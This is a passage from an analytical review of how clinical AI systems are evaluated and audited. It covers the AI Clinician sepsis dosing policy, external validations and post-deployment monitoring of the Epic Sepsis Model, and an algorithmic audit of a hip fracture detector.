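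Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, wrote about the method in general, months before the AI Clinician was published. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the system itself in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

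The most damaging criticism is that a policy of giving no drugs can score higher than the clinicians. Jeter and colleagues noticed this in the original paper's own results, where it happened in most of the 500 versions, and Gottesman and colleagues had already seen it with one of their estimators. It happens because only patients who received neither drug match a no-drug policy, and they are the healthiest. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same effect and, partly for that reason, doesn't use statistical off-policy evaluation.

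Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that it applies to their policy. If the bias were strong, they argue, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This shows only that the AI Clinician differs from the no-treatment policy. Its estimate also depends on patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, and they could be healthier than average for another reason, such as a short stay. A method that can rank a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care needs to pass a test on known bad policies before anyone relies on its other rankings.

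The reply also gives evidence that the policy avoids rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action, while in the other 237, 5% or fewer did. The 5% level may be enough to rule out highly unusual recommendations, but it is a weak basis for estimating what happens when clinicians follow the recommendations for three days.

Another way to check a value is to convert it back into a death rate. Gottesman and colleagues use an approximate formula that allows for the discount on later rewards, which was 1% per step for the AI Clinician. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the 128 units. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or about 6% if the estimate mostly reflects stays of only four steps. Changing the doses of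 two drugs is unlikely to prevent most sepsis deaths, so 84.5 is probably much too high.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is no stronger. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for a random policy and for a policy of no treatment, and both produced the same U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where actual and recommended doses agreed. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends low doses will appear to do well. The reply also identifies a flaw that critics had not raised. The original graph averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over a whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

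Some of Jeter and colleagues' evidence is weaker. They trained their own version of the policy, which recommended nothing for a patient with hours of low blood pressure. But their version used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it was a different policy, and one patient is little evidence about either. Their objection to four-hour steps is stronger. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a clinician gives a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step, the summary of that step can show a normal pressure and a vasopressor. The policy could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data.

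The two sides also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the policy to be rewarded for restoring blood pressure, while the developers cited trials in which treatments that improved such short-term measures did not help patients live longer, or even harmed them. Off-policy evaluation can't settle this disagreement, because it scores a policy against whatever reward its designers chose.

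Learned policies can also change for reasons unrelated to medicine. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a simpler clustering with 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports that another algorithm's sepsis policies also varied with the inputs, the length of a time step, the reward and the random seed. Because a patient's dose should not depend on a random number, an assurance standard could require developers to retrain several times and report how often the versions disagree.

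The developers had never presented the system as finished. Their reply describes it as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Four hazards as tests

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) looked for recommendations that experts would consider dangerous, rather than estimating how many patients would survive. The team included three of the AI Clinician's developers, so this was not an independent audit.

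Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS, the assurance method for machine learning that Imrie and colleagues also adapted. The analyst turns hazards to patients in the setting where the system will be used into safety requirements for the learned component. The developer tests the component against those requirements, changes and retests it if necessary, and records which hazard each result relates to. Festor and colleagues carried out this cycle but left other parts of AMLAS, including tests in actual use, for later.

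The four scenarios cover doses of each drug that are too low and too high. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average blood pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP), measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
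|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B. Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low pressure and probably too little fluid | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D. Too much fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15 and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

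Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The team retrained the system with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for every unsafe decision. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians made and 6% fewer than the original policy recommended.

The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Decisions counted in two scenarios could explain the difference, as could an arithmetic error. With the higher total, the retrained policy's advantage over the clinicians would be 16%.

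The original policy did better than the clinicians in three scenarios, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. The significance test treats decisions as independent, although many come from the same patients, so it probably overstates how certain the results are. The clinicians' decisions are also a questionable standard for comparison. By these definitions, they acted unsafely in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure. As Festor and colleagues acknowledge, some of those patients may have been near the end of life or well enough for the clinician to wait, and patients with certain brain injuries need high blood pressure.

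Festor and colleagues conclude that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90. The clinicians' estimated value was 0. If the rewards still ran from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and a value of 0 would mean that half of them died. But actual 90-day mortality in the 2018 Boston data was 19%. The hazard counts are better evidence because they don't depend on these estimates.

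### Penalties and hard limits

The retrained policy made only 6% fewer unsafe recommendations than the original. A penalty lowers the value assigned to a dangerous dose but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the policy assigns a value of 80 to leaving low blood pressure untreated and 45 to treating it. After a 30-point penalty, leaving it untreated scores 50, so the policy still recommends it. A larger penalty would help in this case, but the right size depends on value estimates that may be wrong. Zhao therefore argues that developers should not express strict clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, "because optimization can trade them away".

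A hard limit removes the dangerous option. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes one method, *shielding*, in which software checks each action the policy proposes against a permitted set and replaces any action outside it. If Festor and colleagues had programmed their four scenarios as such limits, the count of dangerous actions on the same records would have been zero, whatever the policy had learned.

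A count of zero would not make the system safe. A limit at 55 does not protect a patient at 56, a faulty pressure reading can trigger it wrongly, and the replacement dose may also be harmful. For patients who need unusual treatment, the software should probably call a clinician instead of substituting a dose. The list of hazards also has to be complete, and Festor and colleagues name several they left out, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure. A failure mode and effects analysis, which works through how each part of a system could fail, might find others.

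Some hazards arise only over several decisions. Gross cites a 2020 study by Jia and colleagues that used hazard analysis and a safety case to find and reduce unsafe behaviour in a learned sepsis policy. The hazard was a sudden large change in vasopressor dose. Clinicians normally raise and lower these drugs gradually, but nothing makes a policy do so if its only input is the patient's current condition. None of the four scenarios in the table would detect this, because each tests one decision at a time. A jump between 0.1 and 0.6 µg/kg/min may not be reasonable even though each dose can be reasonable for some patients. The test therefore has to compare consecutive doses and set a limit on the change between them.

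### Checking a policy on the trajectories it creates

Festor and colleagues counted unsafe recommendations only in situations that the clinicians' treatment had produced. *Formal verification*, which uses mathematics to establish what a system can do within a model, can also cover situations that would arise from following the policy.

Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 of the Boston records, with 716 patient states and the same 25 actions. The benchmark gives the probability of moving between any two states after each action. Once a policy sets the action for every state, a program called a model checker can calculate the exact probability that a patient will survive, or pass through a dangerous state on the way. Gross trained a new policy, so the results do not describe the AI Clinician.

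The calculation also gives the range of survival possible in the benchmark, from 63.3% with the worst policy to 87.5% with the best. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state with blood pressure in the lowest quarter. These limits help set a pass mark, because every policy would fail a requirement that patients never reach that level.

Gross's policy reached the maximum survival of 87.5%, but its choices depended surprisingly little on the patient's condition. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced survival more than removing any other input. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose, and warns that this may not work outside the benchmark.

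That concern is reasonable because the last dose in hospital records partly reflects what a clinician saw at the bedside. Once the policy controls the doses, the last dose reflects only the policy's own previous choice. Adding past doses to the inputs may help to prevent the sudden jumps that Jia and colleagues studied, but it also lets the policy rely on the last dose as a shortcut. An out-of-distribution test for this would keep the patient's condition the same, vary the previous dose and measure how much the recommendation changes.

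The probabilities are exact only for the benchmark. The benchmark inherits the confounding in records from 2001 to 2012, and its creators say nobody should use it to guide treatment. Within those limits, the method could complement the hazard counts. Gross suggests asking how likely a policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. This question is close to scenario A, but it covers the trajectories the policy itself creates.

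### How clinicians respond to the advice

The AI Clinician recommends a dose and a doctor decides what to give, so a patient's treatment depends on both. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients on a screen. Each doctor saw 16 cases, which came with no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation plus a list of the factors behind it.

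Compared with no advice, the recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 mL an hour. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore had no additional influence. Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the advice, which makes a satisfaction survey poor evidence of how a system affects treatment. The advice made doctors' doses more alike when it was lower than their usual dose, and more varied when it was higher.

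The experiment can't show whether the doctors' decisions improved, because nobody knows the correct dose for these cases. It also can't show whether the doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues mention a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. If a developer's safety argument relies on clinicians to stop bad doses, the developer should include some deliberately bad doses in a simulated test and count how many the clinicians fail to stop.

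Advice can also influence doctors who don't follow it exactly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) separates doctors' choices into treatments that the AI mentioned, neighbouring doses and everything else, and compares them with experts' ratings. An acceptance rate would miss some of this influence because it would count a neighbouring dose as a rejection.

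### How far the evidence has come

Zhao arranges the evidence for learned healthcare policies as a six-rung ladder. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The AI Clinician has some evidence on the first five.

| Rung | Question | Evidence for the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Survival is a meaningful goal, but critics dispute the four-hour steps and the lack of short-term rewards |
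| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | The developers excluded rare transitions, but unrecorded confounders remain possible |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | A high estimate at 128 other units, from a method that can also favour no treatment |
| Stress testing | Does it hold up under plausible changes and failures? | Four hazard scenarios, with fewer unsafe recommendations after retraining |
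| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Small studies of safety and clinicians' opinions |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after release? | None, because the system is not in routine use |

Zhao also proposes that each study include an "evidence card" reporting the effective sample size, results from at least two kinds of off-policy estimator where possible, the share of decisions with too little data behind them, and the highest rung reached. The first three items would have revealed most of the problems with the 2018 estimate when it was published.

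The AI Clinician has reached prospective studies, but their registrations do not describe testing whether it helps patients. In the first, a silent trial called XP1, researchers showed off-duty clinicians batches of recent patient data and the system's recommendations, according to the registration text on Syfrah. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists XP1 as an observational study with an expected enrolment of 15.

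The second study, XP2, was designed to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units in London. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, including both clinicians and patients. The outcomes in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* are clinicians' answers to questions, not patient survival. The questions include whether the dose is appropriate, whether the clinicians will change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last question is a useful safety measure because clinicians can judge what the system would do alone without letting it act.

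At least one newer policy was also tested without treating patients. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on one US database and validated it on another.

A randomized trial would be feasible if the hoped-for benefits were real. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians' reactions to AI treatment recommendations, cites an estimate that policies like the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%. A trial with roughly 400 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that large. A reduction from 20% to 15% would still be a major advance in sepsis care, and a trial would need about 1,800 patients to have the same chance of detecting it.

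## The Epic Sepsis Model: an alert system tested outside its development hospitals

The AI Clinician never reached routine use, but hundreds of US hospitals adopted a simpler sepsis program, the Epic Sepsis Model, before researchers had published much independent evidence about it. Epic Systems, a medical-records company, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. An alert can lead a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, which then enter the record and can change the patient's later scores. Once the model is in use, its alerts therefore affect the data used to evaluate it.

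### How the model works and why hospitals adopted it

The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs such as age, laboratory results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

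The model came with medical record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals also had a strong reason to want it, because early treatment of sepsis saves lives and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Epic had developed and validated the model itself on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

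Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### The Michigan validation

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model covering 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity). It alerted on 18% of all hospitalizations, and 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis (its positive predictive value).

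Among 1,000 hospitalizations at these rates, about 66 patients develop sepsis and 181 trigger an alert. Of those alerts, 22 are for patients with sepsis and 159 are false. The other 44 patients with sepsis never trigger an alert. Alerts on 181 patients picked at random would catch 12 of the 66. Clinicians are already treating most of the 22, and only about five have not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have to check 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert could speed up.

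The positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. If only 2% of patients developed it and the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 4% of alerts would be right instead of 12%. A pass mark for this measure means little without a specified rate of sepsis in the test population.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's response that a higher threshold "would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses". That would reduce false alerts but miss more patients with sepsis, and the model already missed two-thirds of them at a threshold of 6. A more important reason for the gap between the two AUROCs is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering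 antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

### Scores that follow clinicians' suspicions

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a second Michigan study, of 77,000 adult inpatients, which measured how much the model's accuracy depends on when its scores are taken. When the researchers used scores from the whole stay, patients with sepsis scored higher than those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture,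 a test for bacteria in the blood.

The original model's inputs included antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a possible cause of the model's poor performance. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise. If the patient does have sepsis, a test that includes this score counts it as a success, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. Testing at another hospital would not reveal the problem if clinicians there place the same orders when they suspect sepsis. A standard also has to specify which scores count, for example only those generated before the first order for a sepsis test or treatment.

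*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. The model alerted in 41% of visits with sepsis, but in half of those the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes. The paper also reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this figure is less reliable because the paper gives the number of such cases as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another.

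### Differences between hospitals and during COVID-19

Performance also varied within the US. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. One likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

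The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on average, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the number of alerts per day rose by 43% even as the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

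The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even a correct alert might lead to a response unsuited to patients with COVID-19, because hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis. A hospital needs a limit on the number of alerts and someone with the authority to turn the alerts off, because it may have to act before anyone knows whether the model has become less accurate.

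### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

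Three evaluations appeared in 2026, the first by Wong, Currey and colleagues. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Tufts Medicine without retraining it. The table gives their results under versions of Sepsis-3, with positive predictive values at a sensitivity of about 60%.

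| Study | Visits or stays | Could staff see the alerts? | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction | Positive predictive value per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals | 198,494 | No | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, three hospitals | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 14.5% |

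The new version is clearly better. It outperformed the original at all four health systems in the first study, where the original's AUROC per stay ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by just one to three points. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, even though they report no significant loss before clinicians recognized sepsis.

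Local differences remain large even after retraining. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a standard can't set one threshold for every hospital. The 60% figure also excludes some patients with sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At the University of Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those count as missed, the sensitivity there is about 42%.

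The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A developer who chose the definition after seeing the results could therefore raise the reported AUROC by 0.09 without changing the model.

Analyzing single predictions instead of whole stays made an even larger difference at Tufts. A per-stay analysis usually takes one high score for each patient. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. In the per-prediction analysis, they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from six to 24. The ratio of 24 overstates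 the number of interruptions if staff see only one alert while a score stays high, because each of those hours counts separately.

Many hospitals mute repeated alerts, which can hide a useful one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. An evaluation therefore has to test the model with the muting rule in place.

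### TREWS and the effect on patients

These accuracy figures don't measure whether alerts save lives. The best-known evidence that they might comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins used in five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, about 7%, and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At one hospital, the system alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, a change clinicians had asked for.

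A prospective study of TREWS followed 590,736 patients and analyzed the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how patients presented and how sick they were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The relative difference was 18.7%, which implies mortality of roughly 14% instead of 18%.

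Clinicians' behaviour, not randomization, determined which group a patient fell into. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly when the sepsis is straightforward, and slowly when the patient has other illnesses with similar signs or the ward is short of staff. The latter circumstances can also raise the risk of death, and adjustment removes only recorded differences. Because both groups had TREWS, even a perfectly adjusted comparison would estimate the benefit of responding promptly to an alert, not of installing the system. Later accounts often overlook this distinction. For example, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) write in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours.

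Sepsis alerts can be tested in randomized trials. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert to clinicians and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the next four weeks, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In a second trial, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. For the Epic model, Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert, so a change in which patients received a sepsis diagnosis could explain the improvement.

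### Local validation and silent trials

Because hospitals differ, the standard advice is to validate the model locally. Mass General Brigham's evaluation is a good example. The hospitals trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024 and stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. The test therefore used later patients than the training data did, and no alert could influence their treatment.

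A silent trial suits an alert better than a dosing policy. Clinicians choose the treatment whether the alert is silent or live, so the patients in the trial resemble those the model will score in use, at least until staff start responding to its alerts. The trial has to happen before clinicians rely on the alerts. The four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues already relied on them for patient care, so they could not test both versions silently. They did keep the original running in the background after the switch, which is an easy way to compare versions.

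The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has turned some of these lessons into a checklist for sepsis models, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. It includes the time between an alert and antibiotics, results after excluding patients already on antibiotics, and an automated search for groups in which the model performs poorly. It also suggests a failure modes and effects analysis. For several measures, it recommends reporting the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 90%, which is much stricter than the 60% in the 2026 studies. But it sets no minimum value, so a hospital could complete the whole checklist and still have no basis for rejecting a model. Its pre-deployment entries also leave blank how often to repeat each measurement and who is responsible.

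### Monitoring when treatment hides the outcome

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose two kinds of statistical test. One asks whether the data have changed, for example because patients are older or sicker. The other asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ:

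*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ,

where *M*₀ is performance before release and *M*₁ is performance afterwards. In spring 2020 the first test would probably have detected the change in patients, but only the second could have shown whether the alerts had become less accurate.

The second test needs enough patients with a known outcome. For example, a hospital might tolerate a drop of five points from a sensitivity of 60%, when the true figure has fallen to 45%. If it treats the original 60% as exact, it needs about 150 patients with sepsis for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the rates in the 2026 studies, the University of Michigan would see that many in two weeks. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals would together need about eight months, so small hospitals may have to pool their data. Monitoring also needs methods designed for repeated checks, because a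 5% risk of a false alarm each week gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent.

Neither test solves the problem that alerts can change the recorded outcome. If an alert leads clinicians to prevent sepsis, it can be counted as false, as with the blood-pressure warnings that Balcarcel and colleagues describe. An alert can also be wrongly counted as correct, because Sepsis-3 uses orders for cultures and antibiotics to identify suspected infection. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that this kind of problem has no standard solution. They find some reassurance in sepsis rates that did not change after the new version was introduced, but the two errors push the rate in opposite directions and could cancel out.

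Clinicians could help with the second error by reviewing a random sample of charts without knowing which patients triggered an alert. But they can't tell from a chart what would have happened to a patient without early treatment. For that, a hospital needs a comparison group, which it could create by randomly assigning wards to the old or the new version. Every ward would still get alerts, and the hospital could see which version leads to better outcomes.

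## A hip fracture detector: how a systematic failure audit is done

A trial that compares hospital wards can show whether a system helps patients on average, but it shows little about which patients the system fails. Finding those patients requires a deliberate audit of the system's errors. In 2022, researchers in Adelaide published what they believed was the first such audit of a medical AI system, a program that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The program is a simpler starting point than a sequential system because it makes only one decision per image.

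### Accuracy at two hospitals

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a neural network they had trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. They compared it with five radiologists on 400 other images from the hospital's emergency department, half of which showed fractures. The network's AUROC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. At its preset alert threshold of 0.62, the network missed nine of the 200 fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and raised one false alarm on the 200 images without fractures (99.5% specificity).

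The scoring partly explains the detector's lead over the radiologists. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", but the main analysis counted this answer as negative. When the researchers counted it as positive, the radiologists' AUROC rose to 0.985.

The team then ran the network on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with fractures. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.980. But at the same threshold, 0.62, the network missed ten of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75% (95% interval about 60% to 86%), which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider too low for clinical use. The AUROC depends only on how the network ranks images. At Stanford the network still ranked fractures above other images almost every time, but it gave them lower scores, so more fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to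 97.4% and reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same 81 images, so it still needs testing on new ones. The detector would have passed a standard that required only a high AUROC at a second hospital, even though it missed a quarter of the fractures there.

The detector's operating envelope also doesn't cover all hip X-rays, because the researchers excluded images showing metal implants, which removed 27% of the Adelaide hip images. They planned a randomized trial as the next step. Newer studies still often start with stored images. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers 806 patients at four Chinese hospitals.

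### The stages of the audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that the Adelaide team used. The audit starts with *scoping*, in which auditors write down what the system is for and what effect it should have. The hip detector was meant to speed up admission and surgery and to reduce unnecessary scans. Auditors also list outcomes so severe that they should never happen.

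In *mapping*, the auditors describe the system and the care around it, including who sees the output and what might catch a mistake. They then collect *artifacts*, such as descriptions of the datasets, earlier evaluations and the model itself. Liu and colleagues give the training data low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on it and still fail in use. Liu and colleagues also argue that a hospital can do most of an audit without the system's code, as long as the developer lets it submit its own cases and see the outputs.

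The auditors look for the failures themselves during *testing* and decide what to do about them during *reflection*. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add a human check, restrict use or withdraw the system. It can also agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which it switches the system off. The audit ends with a report and a plan for the next audit.

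The Adelaide developers audited their own model, so the audit was not independent. Hospitals can also audit AI systems. University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists was adding audits to its practice standards. The college recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly, though Liu and colleagues note that such radiologists are rare.

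### Scoring possible failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is part of the mapping stage. The team lists how each step of a process could fail and scores each failure to decide which needs attention first. It usually scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number*.

The hip audit scored each failure's severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity score of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency score of 4 meant several times a day. The audit left out detection because most of the failures would be hard to notice, so the detection scores hardly varied. The scores below are invented to show how the full method works, including detection. A detection score of 4 means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time.

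| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold is wrong for a new hospital, so the detector misses many fractures | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| False alarm leads to an unnecessary scan | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Detector misses a fracture in a bone altered by disease | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Detector misses a fracture that any doctor would see | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Multiplying the scores ranks an unnecessary scan above a missed fracture that could kill. This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, because the scores only put levels in order. A severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2. If the team numbered the same four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 8, the missed fracture in diseased bone would score 24 and rank above the scan, which would still score 16.

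Liu and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable risk. They use it only to rank failures, but the table shows that even the ranking can mislead. It is safer to review every failure with the highest severity, whatever its number.

### Looking for the groups that fail

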